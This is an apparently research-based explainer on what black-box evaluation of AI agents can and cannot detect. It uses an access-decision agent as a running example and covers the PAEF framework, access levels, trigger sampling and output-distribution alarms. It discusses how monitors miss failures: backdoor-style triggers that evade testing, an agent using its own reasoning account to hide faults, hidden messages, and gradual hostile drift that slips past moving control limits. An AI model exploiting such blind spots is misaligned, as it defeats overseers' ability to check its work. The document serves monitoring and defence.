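# Limits of Black-Box Evaluation of AI Agents: What Final Outputs Show and What Requires Intermediate Steps and Model Inputs

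## What an agent exposes and what monitoring asks of it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of steps, often calling tools such as databases or search engines, to complete a task. A run is one execution of the agent on one request. It may contain dozens of steps, but the person who made the request usually sees only the final output, such as an answer, a decision or a finished document. Black-box evaluation means judging the agent without records of the steps behind that output. Evaluators often have no other option. A company that rents an agent from a supplier may receive only the agent's replies, and so may a regulator who investigates after something has gone wrong.

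Replies are also an imperfect guide to what the agent did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of a run, including tool calls and intermediate results, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but an evaluator has to check the airline's database to learn whether the reservation exists.

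### An access-decision agent

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a five-step pipeline that identifies a client, fetches a profile, scores risk, applies rules and formats the result. It also describes a service that decides whether a user may open a resource. Combining the two gives an example of an agent that handles access requests. Suppose Maria Santos, who works for a client firm, asks through a web page to open a payments ledger.

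| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the client | The name, firm and email address in the request; a list of possible matches | One client record, with a confidence score |
| Fetch the profile | The number of that record | Role, contract status and recent activity |
| Score the risk | The profile, the request and the scoring instructions | A risk score and the factors behind it |
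| Apply the rules | The score, the role and the access policy | Grant or refuse |
| Write the reply | The decision and a reason code | "We can't open this ledger for you. Your account's risk level is too high." |

Santos sees the two sentences in the last cell. Their wording doesn't show whether every step worked. The first step may have picked a different Maria Santos, or the profile service may have timed out and returned last month's copy. Or the refusal may be right but produced by a contract rule, in which case the sentence about risk is wrong.

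This agent is simpler than many because its steps run in a fixed order. In others, the model chooses which tool to call next and when to stop, so even the number of steps varies from run to run.

Requests can also arrive through more than one entry point. People use the web page, while a client firm's software sends requests directly through an API. In the service that Pandey describes, the web page sent a question in ordinary language with a block of context, while the API sent structured fields. The model reached different decisions on the same underlying question when it came through different entry points.

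### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find out about the Santos case depends on what they can see and on what they can do.

With output-only observation, the evaluator sees final outputs as they arrive but does not choose the requests. For the access agent, the evaluator can count the grants and refusals and read their wording. Query access also lets the evaluator send chosen requests and read the final outputs, so the evaluator can repeat a request later or change one detail and send it again.

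Step access lets the evaluator read what each step produced, including tool calls and their results, so the evaluator would see which client record the agent chose in the first step. Input access covers the model input, meaning everything the model receives at a step: instructions, the request, retrieved documents, memory and earlier tool results. Some checks require changing the model input as well as reading it. White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights and the numbers it computes as it processes text, called activations.

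In practice, access does not fit neatly into levels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that an investigator may have logs without the system prompts (the standing instructions to the model), or weights without the training data.

Papers use the term "black box" for both output-only observation and query access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as letting auditors design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the same way and adds that evaluators sometimes also see the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. Pandey applies the term to agents that expose only final outputs, within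 a framework for monitoring production traffic, where the requests come from customers.

Which checks are possible depends on whether an evaluator can query the agent or only watch its outputs. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the web page and the API treat the same request differently. With query access, the evaluator can send one question through both and compare the decisions. Without it, the evaluator has to wait until two customers ask the same thing, one through the web page and one through the API, and needs some record of the requests to notice that they did.

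Other papers use the term even more broadly. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies "black-box" even when a developer can read every agent's output at every step but none of the inputs. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, a black-box agent is one whose memory and context management are hidden, yet the training system records the full context that reaches the model at each call, which is input access by the definitions above. A claim about "black-box agents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these situations it refers to.

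The term "grey box" is also ambiguous. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view inside the model, such as its activations or sampling probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a view of prompts, logs and tool-call traces, but not of the model's internals. The second meaning is much closer to what someone monitoring the access agent would want.

Step access and input access need separate names because a failure can remain unexplained when only one is available. Suppose the record of the third step contains only the words "high risk". Without the model input, nobody can tell whether the model misjudged the correct profile or was given the wrong one and judged it correctly. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failed runs in Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose logs contain agents' outputs but not their inputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could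 not reliably identify the agent and step responsible. For their own benchmark, they recorded each step's complete input context, response, and raw tool logs with the tool's name, arguments, outputs and status.

### Who gets which view

The difficulty of investigating an agent depends on the investigator's access to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial-advice agent that begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm that deployed it can compare logs, prompts and retrieved documents, and can replay the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The company that supplies the model can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from them, with less confidence in the conclusion. Santos's employer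 would be in roughly the same position as the regulator if it wanted to know why the access agent keeps refusing its staff.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the enterprise agents, the category to which an access-decision agent would belong, it was unclear from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user hit a rate limit. The index is based on public documentation, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, without tests of its own, so a paying customer may well see more than these counts suggest.

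Some agents are opaque by design. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for delegating work from one agent to another, and its designers assumed that neither agent would see inside the other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the delegating side gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task, the task's states (working, completed, failed and so on) and whatever the task produces. It does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If the company behind the access agent delegated the profile fetch to a supplier's agent over A2A, it could keep full records of the other four steps but would have little more than a profile and the word "completed" for the fetch.

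### What monitoring asks

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to identify six categories of monitoring for AI systems in use. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers quality and transparency for the people who deal with the system. The other three categories are security, compliance with laws and standards, and large-scale impacts on society.

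For the access agent, these become fairly concrete questions. Do the right people get access? Does the profile service respond, and with current data? Can a refused customer understand why? Could an outsider trick the agent into opening the ledger, and would the stated reason for a refusal satisfy an auditor? Final outputs help answer most of these questions, but several depend on facts that no reply contains. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties, components and reasoning among the gaps practitioners reported. One workshop participant said of third-party applications that "we just don't have visibility" into how they would treat the participant's data.

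### The PAEF framework

Pandey, an independent researcher, proposed the Production Agentic Evaluation Framework (PAEF) in May 2026 to turn such questions into measurements. Pandey's motivation was that established tests of language models and agents, such as HELM and AgentBench, run one episode at a time in controlled sessions, unlike agents in production. A production agent makes chains of decisions for months while its models, prompts and data change, and its mistakes affect real people. Pandey worries that the usual dashboards show no problem throughout. A model can maintain an AUC of 0.87 (a standard measure of how well its scores separate positive cases from negative ones) and still make systematically wrong decisions about one group of users.

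The framework starts from seven failure modes and assigns each to one of five dimensions of measurement.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading decision error | Later steps accept an early mistake and build on it | Cascade uncertainty |
| Silent degradation of tools | A struggling tool returns stale or partial data in a valid format, and the run continues as normal | Tool reliability |
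| Distribution collapse | Outputs narrow to a few patterns while accuracy holds steady | Distribution health |
| Consistency collapse | The same request gets different decisions through different surfaces | Cross-surface consistency |
| Explanation-decision decoupling | A correct decision comes with an incorrect reason | Explanation validity |
| Correctness erosion under latency pressure | Under heavy load the system skips work to answer on time | Tool reliability |
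| Proxy goal convergence | The system improves on a measurable stand-in, such as clicks, and drifts from its real purpose | Distribution health |

Cascade uncertainty tracks confidence from step to step to find low-confidence results that lead to high-confidence ones later. Tool reliability measures how many tool responses are incomplete and whether slow tools coincide with poor decisions. Distribution health measures whether the mix of final outputs stays as varied and stable over time as it should. To test explanation validity, an evaluator changes the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the decision changes. Cross-surface consistency is the share of equivalent requests that get the same decision regardless of the surface they come through.

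In a short passage on the framework's limitations, Pandey writes that distribution health and cross-surface consistency are "fully applicable" to black-box agents, which expose only final outputs. Cascade uncertainty and explanation validity require access to intermediate step outputs and model inputs, so for these agents they need additional instrumentation, meaning software that records this data while the agent runs.

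Pandey does not place the fifth dimension, tool reliability, on either side. This dimension depends mainly on the state of each tool call (success, partial or failed), which Santos's two-sentence refusal does not show, so tool reliability seems to belong with the checks that need records.

The evidence behind the framework is thin. Pandey ran four experiments, on cascading errors, silent tool degradation, distribution collapse and explanation decoupling. In describing the set-up, Pandey says the traces were synthetic, generated to reproduce statistical patterns seen in production, but in the limitations section says all the experiments used public benchmark datasets. These statements conflict, and the first is more believable because Pandey describes simulated tool calls and constructed pipelines in the individual experiments.

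If so, each experiment shows that a formula responds to a pattern its author put into the data, but not how often the pattern occurs in a working agent or how many false alarms the formula would raise. The failure modes come from Pandey's observations of systems that handle on the order of a billion events a day, but the paper gives no production data that a reader could check. Its alert thresholds are heuristic and need tuning for each domain.

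Cross-surface consistency, one of the two dimensions that supposedly can still be fully measured in a black-box agent, received only a qualitative check, and none of the four experiments varied what the evaluator could see. The claim about black-box agents is therefore an inference from the data each measure uses, and the way to test it is to check where each quantity in the formulas would come from.

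## Deciding which checks the available access allows

Any check on an agent must treat two runs alike if they look identical in everything the evaluator sees. This is because the verdict on a run r is g(V(r)), where V(r) is everything the evaluator sees of the run and g is the method that turns this view into a verdict.

1. The verdict on run r is g(V(r)).
2. If V(r₁) = V(r₂), then g(V(r₁)) = g(V(r₂)).

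A better method doesn't help, because a more capable judge or a longer list of grading criteria changes g but not V. If the method involves chance, as it often does when a language model is the judge, it is equally likely to flag either run.

Mahran (2026) proves essentially this rule for AI evaluation in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Engineers have applied a version of it to machines for much longer. According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system is not diagnosable if, however long an observer waits after a fault, some faulty run still has the same observed trace as some fault-free run.

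### Two agents with the same replies

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's policy and confirm that the order is eligible before issuing a refund. The refund tool doesn't enforce these steps.

Suppose agent A follows the procedure and agent B skips the eligibility check. An eligible customer asks for a refund. Both agents pay the correct amount and send the same reply, so an evaluator who sees only the request and the reply has to pass both or fail both.

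Query access can help because it lets the evaluator see replies to a whole set of requests. For example, the evaluator could ask for a refund on an order that is past its return window. Agent A would refuse and agent B would pay. But some required checks never change a reply. If the procedure also tells the agent to log a reason before it opens a customer's file, and agent B never does, its replies won't show the omission, whatever the request. An evaluator who can open the file log can see more than the replies, and Mohammadi notes that the result doesn't cover judges with such extra access.

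### From a failure to the access it needs

The rule can be turned into a procedure for planning a check:

1. Name the failure.
2. Write down a good case and a bad case, as alike as possible.
3. Ask what differs between them.
4. Find the least access that shows the difference.

The access agent's refusal of Maria Santos could be correct or mistaken, and the reply would be the same word for word. The refusal is correct if the agent found the right client record and her risk score is too high. It is mistaken if the agent picked the record of a different Maria Santos, whose score is too high, and refused someone it should have let in. The two cases first differ in the output of the first step, the client record, so telling them apart requires at least step access.

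In practice the evaluator sees only one of the two cases and can't tell from a record number alone whose record it should be. The evaluator also needs something to compare the number with, such as the email address in the request, which is part of the model input at that step.

The two cases need to be alike because a pair that is easy to tell apart can make final outputs seem better at revealing mistakes than they are. If the other Maria Santos had closed her account, the reply might have mentioned it, and the final output would then have been enough to catch that mistake.

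More access can improve detection even after a judge has begun to distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested language-model judges on errors that left a medical agent's final answer unchanged. When the judges saw only the answer, the rate at which they flagged faulty runs minus the rate for correct runs was −0.01. This difference rose to 0.46 when they also saw the tool calls, and to 0.81 when the tools' responses were added.

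Still, it is worth looking for the least access that works, because records cost money to keep and may contain private data. Engineers face a similar problem with sensors, which use power and computing time. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) gives an example in which an observer can leave the sensor for one event off until another event has happened. The access agent's operator could do something similar by saving the full list of possible matches only when a name matches more than one client. The smallest sufficient set is hard to compute for large systems. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for systems with clocks, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. For an agent with five steps, a person can work through the cases by hand.

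The answer also depends on whether the evaluator wants to detect a failure (know that something went wrong) or diagnose it (know what went wrong). If Santos complains and a manager confirms that she should have had access, the company has detected a failure without any records of the steps. But it still doesn't know whether the agent chose the wrong record or read an old profile. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction but calls a system "diagnosable" if an observer can tell that a fault has occurred, and "isolatable" if the observer can also tell which type it was.

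### The five PAEF dimensions

The same procedure, applied to the formulas in Pandey's framework, gives the following picture.

| Dimension | What the formula uses | Least access to detect a failure | What diagnosis also takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution health | Counts of final outputs in each category | Output-only observation, for a change in the mix | The requests, to rule out a change in customers; step access, to find a cause inside the agent |
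| Cross-surface consistency | Pairs of equivalent requests and the decision on each | Query access through every surface, or a log of requests and decisions | Input access, to compare what each surface passed to the model |
| Tool reliability | The state and response time of each tool call, and the quality of decisions | Step access that includes the tools' results | Input access, to see whether later steps used the bad data |
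| Cascade uncertainty | A confidence score for each step | Step access, if the steps produce scores | Input access, to tell a bad input from a bad judgement |
| Explanation validity | The weight the explanation gives each factor, and how far the decision moves when that factor changes | Query access for factors in the request; for others, input access with the ability to change the input | Changes to factors the explanation left out, to find the real reason |

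Pandey calls distribution health "fully applicable" to black-box agents. This is true of the arithmetic, because the formulas need only counts once the evaluator has sorted the outputs into categories.

The counts can still miss many errors. Suppose the access agent refuses 50 of its 500 requests every day. One day a fault makes it refuse 50 people who qualify and admit 50 who don't. The proportion of refusals stays the same, and so does every score that depends only on that proportion. Mahran proves a general version of this for hidden messages, showing that a monitor that reads one output at a time cannot detect a change that preserves the frequency of each of the monitor's categories, even if many individual outputs move from one category to another.

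Distribution health also has to cover proxy goal convergence. To check for it, Pandey compares short-term scores, such as clicks, with later outcomes, such as whether customers stay. The later outcomes aren't in the final outputs either.

Pandey describes cross-surface consistency in the same way, but it needs a larger qualification because its formula starts from pairs of equivalent requests, which observing outputs alone doesn't provide. In the access service that Pandey describes, the team found the inconsistency by building paired tests, with the same question in several forms, and by replaying requests across channels. An evaluator can fully apply this dimension if they can send requests through each surface or have a log of them.

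Applying the procedure confirms that checking tool reliability requires access to the agent's intermediate steps, because Santos can get the same refusal whether the agent reads today's profile or last month's copy. An outside evaluator might notice more wrong approvals or slower replies, but neither would identify the profile service as the cause.

Access to intermediate steps may not be enough if the records lack detail. Pandey reports that in the incident behind this dimension, the system logs showed no failures even though the profile service's responses lacked critical fields. A log that holds only "success" or "error" for each call would look the same whether or not those fields were missing. The evaluator needs the results of each call, and also the date of the data to detect a copy that is complete but old.

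Pandey requires both step outputs and model inputs for cascade uncertainty, but the formula uses only each step's confidence score, so an evaluator could compute it with step access alone. Input access is still useful because the scores can't distinguish a confident correct match from an equally confident wrong one.

The access needed to check explanation validity depends on what the explanation cites. If the agent says it refused Santos because of an unregistered email address, an evaluator with query access can resend the request with a registered one. If the agent cites the risk score, which an earlier step computed, the evaluator has to change that score inside the run.

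### Structural and incidental blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines its title phrase as any situation in which a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if some available signal could reveal it but nobody monitors that signal.

Fixing structural blindness requires a new kind of access or measurement, whereas incidental blindness can be fixed by setting up a check on data the company already has. One of Bajaj's opening cases is the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. No such policy existed, and nothing in the system compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's rules. This blindness looks incidental, since the reply and the written policy would have been enough to catch the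 error.

Whether the blindness is structural or incidental depends on what the observer can access. When agent B skips the eligibility check, the blindness is structural for a customer who sees only replies. It is incidental for the company that runs the desk if the company stores the tool calls but has never written a rule to check them.

Bajaj's own example of the structural kind shows that the classification depends heavily on what counts as "available". A bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, corrupted the training updates while the loss and reward curves looked normal. Bajaj calls this structural because no measurement taken during training could have exposed it. However, a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, both of which were public.

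To find out how common silent failures are, Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This figure excludes 14 composite incidents that Bajaj wrote based on anonymised company cases.

The 53% describes these 36 cases, not AI systems in general. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator tend to be severe, and Bajaj rated 81% of the 36 as high or critical. The sources include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and has no language model. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that class, 14 of 31 cases are silent, or 45%.

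Bajaj assigned the labels alone. Pandey, a second annotator, agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample, but the reported agreement covers the class of failure, not whether the failure was silent. The figure also doesn't separate structural from incidental cases. Bajaj judges most of the failures in three of the six classes to be incidental but gives no count, so these data don't show how often better access would have been necessary.

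### When another monitor helps

Adding another judge is a natural response to a missed failure, and Mahran gives an exact condition for when this lets the monitors distinguish more cases. Each monitor sorts the possible cases into groups and cannot distinguish cases in the same group. Several monitors together can distinguish any two cases that at least one of them can. A new monitor therefore improves on the existing ones only if it distinguishes a pair of cases that none of them can.

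Mahran gives an example of twenty solutions to a problem, one for each combination of a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge that reads only the answer sorts them into ten groups of two. No other judge that reads only the answer can separate them further, however elaborate its criteria. A crude monitor that reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into just two groups, valid and flawed, but combined with the first judge, it separates all twenty.

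For the access agent, this means that a plain log of tool calls could be more useful than five extra language models reading the refusals. Mahran's result does not cover voting, and extra judges may still reduce random error, since real judges are inconsistent and a majority vote can average out their mistakes. But extra judges cannot detect a difference that does not appear in the reply.

Who writes the new record also matters. Mahran shows that if an agent controls one source of evidence, such as its own account of its reasoning, it can use that source to hide only what every other source misses. This holds if the evaluator checks the sources against each other and the agent can't affect the others. An entry that the profile service writes in its own log is therefore better evidence than the access agent's statement that it fetched the profile. Obtaining such records usually involves instrumentation.

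### Rare triggers

An evaluator will miss even a failure that would be obvious in the reply if no test request causes it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies systems that behave safely except on certain requests, called triggers.

Suppose each test request has an independent probability ε of being a trigger. The probability that m requests all miss is (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). To meet a trigger with probability 1 − η, it is enough to make e^(−εm) no larger than η, which gives

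m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε.

If one request in a thousand is a trigger and the evaluator wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one, then ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and the formula gives m = 2,996 requests. For a 99% chance, it gives 4,606. Srivastava presents the formula as a requirement, but the derivation shows only that this many requests are enough. The exact minimum for 95% is 2,995, only one fewer. The average wait for a trigger is 1,000 requests, but an evaluator who stops there has a 37% chance of having seen none.

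Live traffic can supply these numbers quickly. Pandey considers agents that make ten thousand access decisions an hour, and at that rate 2,996 requests arrive in about 18 minutes. The person monitoring such an agent still has to recognise its wrong decisions, which is easier in a test where the right answer is known.

Srivastava's main worry is a trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. A developer might test a self-driving car with hardly any snow and then sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region. Let δ be the trigger's frequency in use, and L the difference in average loss between trigger requests and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an evaluator who draws m random test requests, Srivastava proves that the expected error in the estimated risk, for the worse of two possible systems, is at least

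(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the access agent gets every request wrong when it involves a person with two records in the client database, and gets every other request right. Requests involving such people make up 0.1% of the test set, but 20% of live requests after two client firms merge. The agent's error rate is therefore 0.1% in the test and 20% in use after the merger.

An evaluator who runs 100 tests has a 90% chance of never encountering a duplicate record. In that case, the faulty agent and the sound one give identical replies, so by the identical-view rule the evaluator must give both the same estimate. With δ = 0.2 and L = 1, Srivastava's formula gives a lower bound of 4.5 percentage points on the evaluator's error. The real limit is twice that, 9 points, because any single estimate must be off by at least 10 points on average across the two agents, and the replies are identical 90%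 of the time. Srivastava's proof gives half the real limit because it counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint. After 3,000 tests, the published bound falls to about a quarter of a point.

Choosing requests deliberately can be far more efficient than drawing them at random. An evaluator who suspects that duplicate records cause failures can test a duplicate immediately. But Srivastava also constructs systems whose triggers are scattered as if at random among all possible requests, so no strategy with m queries has more than an mε chance of finding one. In another construction, only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce a trigger. Srivastava says these worst cases don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

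Srivastava argues that white-box access avoids the problem of rarity. The evaluator uses a probe, which inspects the model's internals and flags requests that put it in its trigger state. If the probe flags a share α₁ of trigger requests and correctly passes a share α₀ of the others, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk in use to within t, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, the theorem asks for

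(18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

live requests, and the same number of test requests. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of request, with t and η both at 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each.

The comparison with black-box testing is uneven because Srivastava's black-box evaluators get no live requests. If they did, and could tell which replies were wrong, they could average the errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound used in Srivastava's proof, 738 live requests would give the same precision without a probe. The probe therefore has an advantage only when nobody can score the live replies.

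The theorem's correction for the probe's errors also contains a mistake. For the same probe and the agent that fails on 20% of live requests, Srivastava's formulas converge to a risk of 0.11 as the sample grows, even if all the losses come from live requests. The proof multiplies the average loss in the flagged and unflagged groups by the size of each group, but the estimator omits those sizes. A correct version has to divide by the trigger's frequency in the data that supply the losses. If those data are test requests, the divisor is 0.001, so the trigger's rarity is a problem again.

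Finally, the evaluator has to know how good the probe is. Measuring the share of triggers it catches requires a set of known trigger requests, and an evaluator who had such a set could send them to the agent and read the replies.

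## Tracking the distribution of final outputs

An evaluator who sees only final outputs can start by measuring distribution health, which requires only counts of those outputs. This is mainly a way to detect distribution collapse. Pandey describes a recommendation system that learned a narrow pattern that reliably drew engagement, so it showed people increasingly repetitive content while its AUC stayed above 0.85. People browsed less and stopped scrolling sooner, but the click rate stayed flat. The team took one to two weeks to confirm the problem because it wasn't tracking how varied the recommendations were.

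### Setting up the check

The evaluator first chooses the output categories. For the access agent, these could be a grant, a refusal for each stated reason (identity, contract or risk), a request for more information, and "other". Maria Santos's reply would count as a refusal for risk. If the only categories were "grant" and "refuse", the evaluator would miss a shift from contract refusals to risk refusals, but if there were fifty, most would be nearly empty. The method for sorting replies, whether a keyword rule or another language model, has to stay the same, because otherwise a change in the method will look like a change in the agent.

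The evaluator then needs a reference period, which should cover several whole weeks, since Monday's requests may differ from Saturday's. Someone should also check a sample of the agent's decisions from that period by hand, because if the agent was already picking the wrong client records, the monitor will treat those mistakes as normal.

The last two choices are how many outputs to compare with the reference at a time (the window) and how large a difference justifies an investigation (the alarm rule).

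### Pandey's three measures

Let n be the number of outputs in the window, K the number of categories and pₖ the share of outputs in category k. Pandey's normalised entropy is

H = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ.

It is 0 when every output falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. The diversity score and the repeat rate are

D = (number of categories that appear)/n

R = (count of the most common category)/min(n, K_top),

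where K_top is the length of a list of top outputs, 20 in Pandey's experiment. The overall score is a weighted average of H, D and 1 − R.

Pandey tested these measures on five simulated weeks of 100 outputs each. The last column below recomputes the entropy with K fixed at 20.

| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Diversity | Repeat rate | Published entropy | Entropy with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
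| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

Pandey's simulation holds accuracy nearly constant by design while the outputs collapse. It therefore can't show what accuracy does during a real collapse, though Bajaj cites it as empirical evidence of evaluation blindness. It also can't support Pandey's claim that entropy falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does, because accuracy never falls in the simulation.

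The published entropy is higher in week 4, which has 8 categories, than in week 1, which has 20. If K were fixed at 20, the normalized entropy of 8 categories could be at most log 8/log 20, or 0.69. Pandey therefore seems to have divided by the logarithm of the number of categories present each week, which removes most of the collapse from the measure. The drop in week 3 is obvious when K is fixed.

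Even a correct entropy score can stay the same after a drastic change, because it doesn't depend on which category has which share. Entropy is 0.47 whether an agent grants 90% of requests and refuses 10% or does the reverse. An access agent also has no reason to aim for high entropy, since deciding by coin toss would give it the maximum score of 1. The evaluator should therefore compare each category's share with its share in the reference period.

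The diversity score depends on window size. Twenty categories in 1,000 outputs score 0.020, lower than the collapsed week's 0.030. Dividing by K instead of n would give 1, 0.4 and 0.15 for the three stages of the simulation. Windows should still be the same size, because small ones miss rare categories by chance. A category that makes up 1% of outputs will be absent from 37% of windows of 100 outputs.

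The published repeat rate for week 1, 0.225, doesn't fit a count over the whole window or over only 20 outputs. If the count covers the whole window, some category in week 1 must have at least 5 of the 100 outputs, so the score should be at least 5/20 = 0.25. The most common category in week 5, with about 60 outputs, would score 60/20 = 3, although a rate shouldn't exceed 1. If the count covers only 20 outputs, 0.225 would mean four and a half of them. The largest category's share of the window is simpler and always lies between 0 and 1.

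### Choosing an alarm rule

Suppose the access agent normally approves 78% of requests. To compare two windows at a 5% false-alarm rate, with an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

outputs in each. A fall from 78% to 70% takes about 470, but a fall to 76% takes about 6,900. At 500 requests a day, that is the difference between one day and two weeks.

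A chi-square test compares the counts for several categories at once with those expected from the reference period. Free text may have no natural categories, but its measurable features can be compared instead. *You've Changed*, a 2025 paper on detecting modified language models, compares features such as word count and the proportion of long words using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The paper reports that this method can effectively tell pairs of models apart.

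A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single comparison, but a daily check at that rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A common alternative is a control chart, which raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from its reference average. With 500 requests a day and a reference average of 78%, the limits are 72.4% and 83.6%, and a daily check produces about one false alarm a year. Using a separate chart for each of twenty categories would raise the total to about twenty false alarms a year.

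The control chart is slow to detect small changes because it tests each day separately. If approvals fell to 76%, it would take about a month on average to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence across days. To detect this fall, it adds 0.087 to a running total for each refusal and subtracts 0.026 for each approval, but the total never goes below zero. With the alarm set at a total of 5.4, it would detect the fall in about eight days, still with about one false alarm a year.

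These figures assume independent requests. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that this assumption is often unrealistic, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. A batch job that submits 200 nearly identical requests provides much less evidence than 200 requests from unrelated people. The evaluator can replay the alarm rule over several months of past outputs to see how often it would have fired.

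Evaluators also need to decide how to update the reference period. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned from one another. With a fixed reference, ordinary learning kept triggering alarms. A moving reference based on the latest 200 steps avoided this and clearly showed when one agent turned hostile over 10 steps. But when the agent turned hostile over 800 steps, the control limits shifted with it, so the change mostly stayed within them. An evaluator can use a moving reference to detect sudden faults and occasionally compare current outputs with the original period to detect gradual ones.

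### Changed requests or a changed agent

An alarm shows that the outputs changed, but the cause may lie outside the agent. Suppose the access agent approves 90% of simple requests, such as opening a shared folder, and 50% of complex ones, such as temporary access to a ledger. With 70% simple requests, it approves

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

If a new client firm changes the mix to 50% simple and 50% complex requests, the overall approval rate falls to 70%, even though the agent treats each kind of request as before. The rate would also be 70% if the mix stayed the same and the approval rate for simple requests fell to about 78.6%. These two cases can't be distinguished from the overall approval rate, even with a larger sample of approvals and refusals.

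Such shifts in requests are common. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied real prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, which measures how similar collections of text are, with lower scores meaning a larger difference. Scores averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and only 0.05 between prompts from different regions. The scores describe the wording and content of prompts, so they don't show how much any agent's decisions would shift, but they are a reason not to assume by default that the mix of requests is stable.

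If the company logs the type of each request, it can calculate separate approval rates for simple and complex requests. This method needs data beyond the outputs, and it fails if requests within a type also become harder.

The alternative, which requires query access, is to send the agent a fixed set of test requests at regular intervals. If 70% of them are simple and 30% complex, an unchanged agent will keep approving about 78% of the set, whoever its customers are. An agent that has become stricter on simple requests will approve only about 70%.

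A fixed set also lets the evaluator compare individual decisions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, defines behavioural drift between two versions as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

the probability that request x gets a different outcome from version t + 1 than from version t. The earlier example of 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong approvals among 500 requests, which left the overall rate unchanged, would show up as a drift of 20% on a test set that resembles those requests.

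Some drift is random. An agent that approves a borderline request half the time will give a different decision on half of all repeats, so the evaluator should run the unchanged agent twice to find its normal rate of disagreement. The test accounts need to stay unchanged too, since an expired contract would justify a new refusal. They should also connect to a dummy ledger, because otherwise every successful test opens a real ledger.

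A stable result on the test set doesn't prove that the agent is unchanged. A fault may affect only requests outside the set, so *RADE* calls for a fresh set alongside the permanent one. *RADE* also notes that the drift statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the agent still refuses Santos but gives a different reason, a grant-or-refuse comparison will show no drift.

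### When the measured goal is the wrong one

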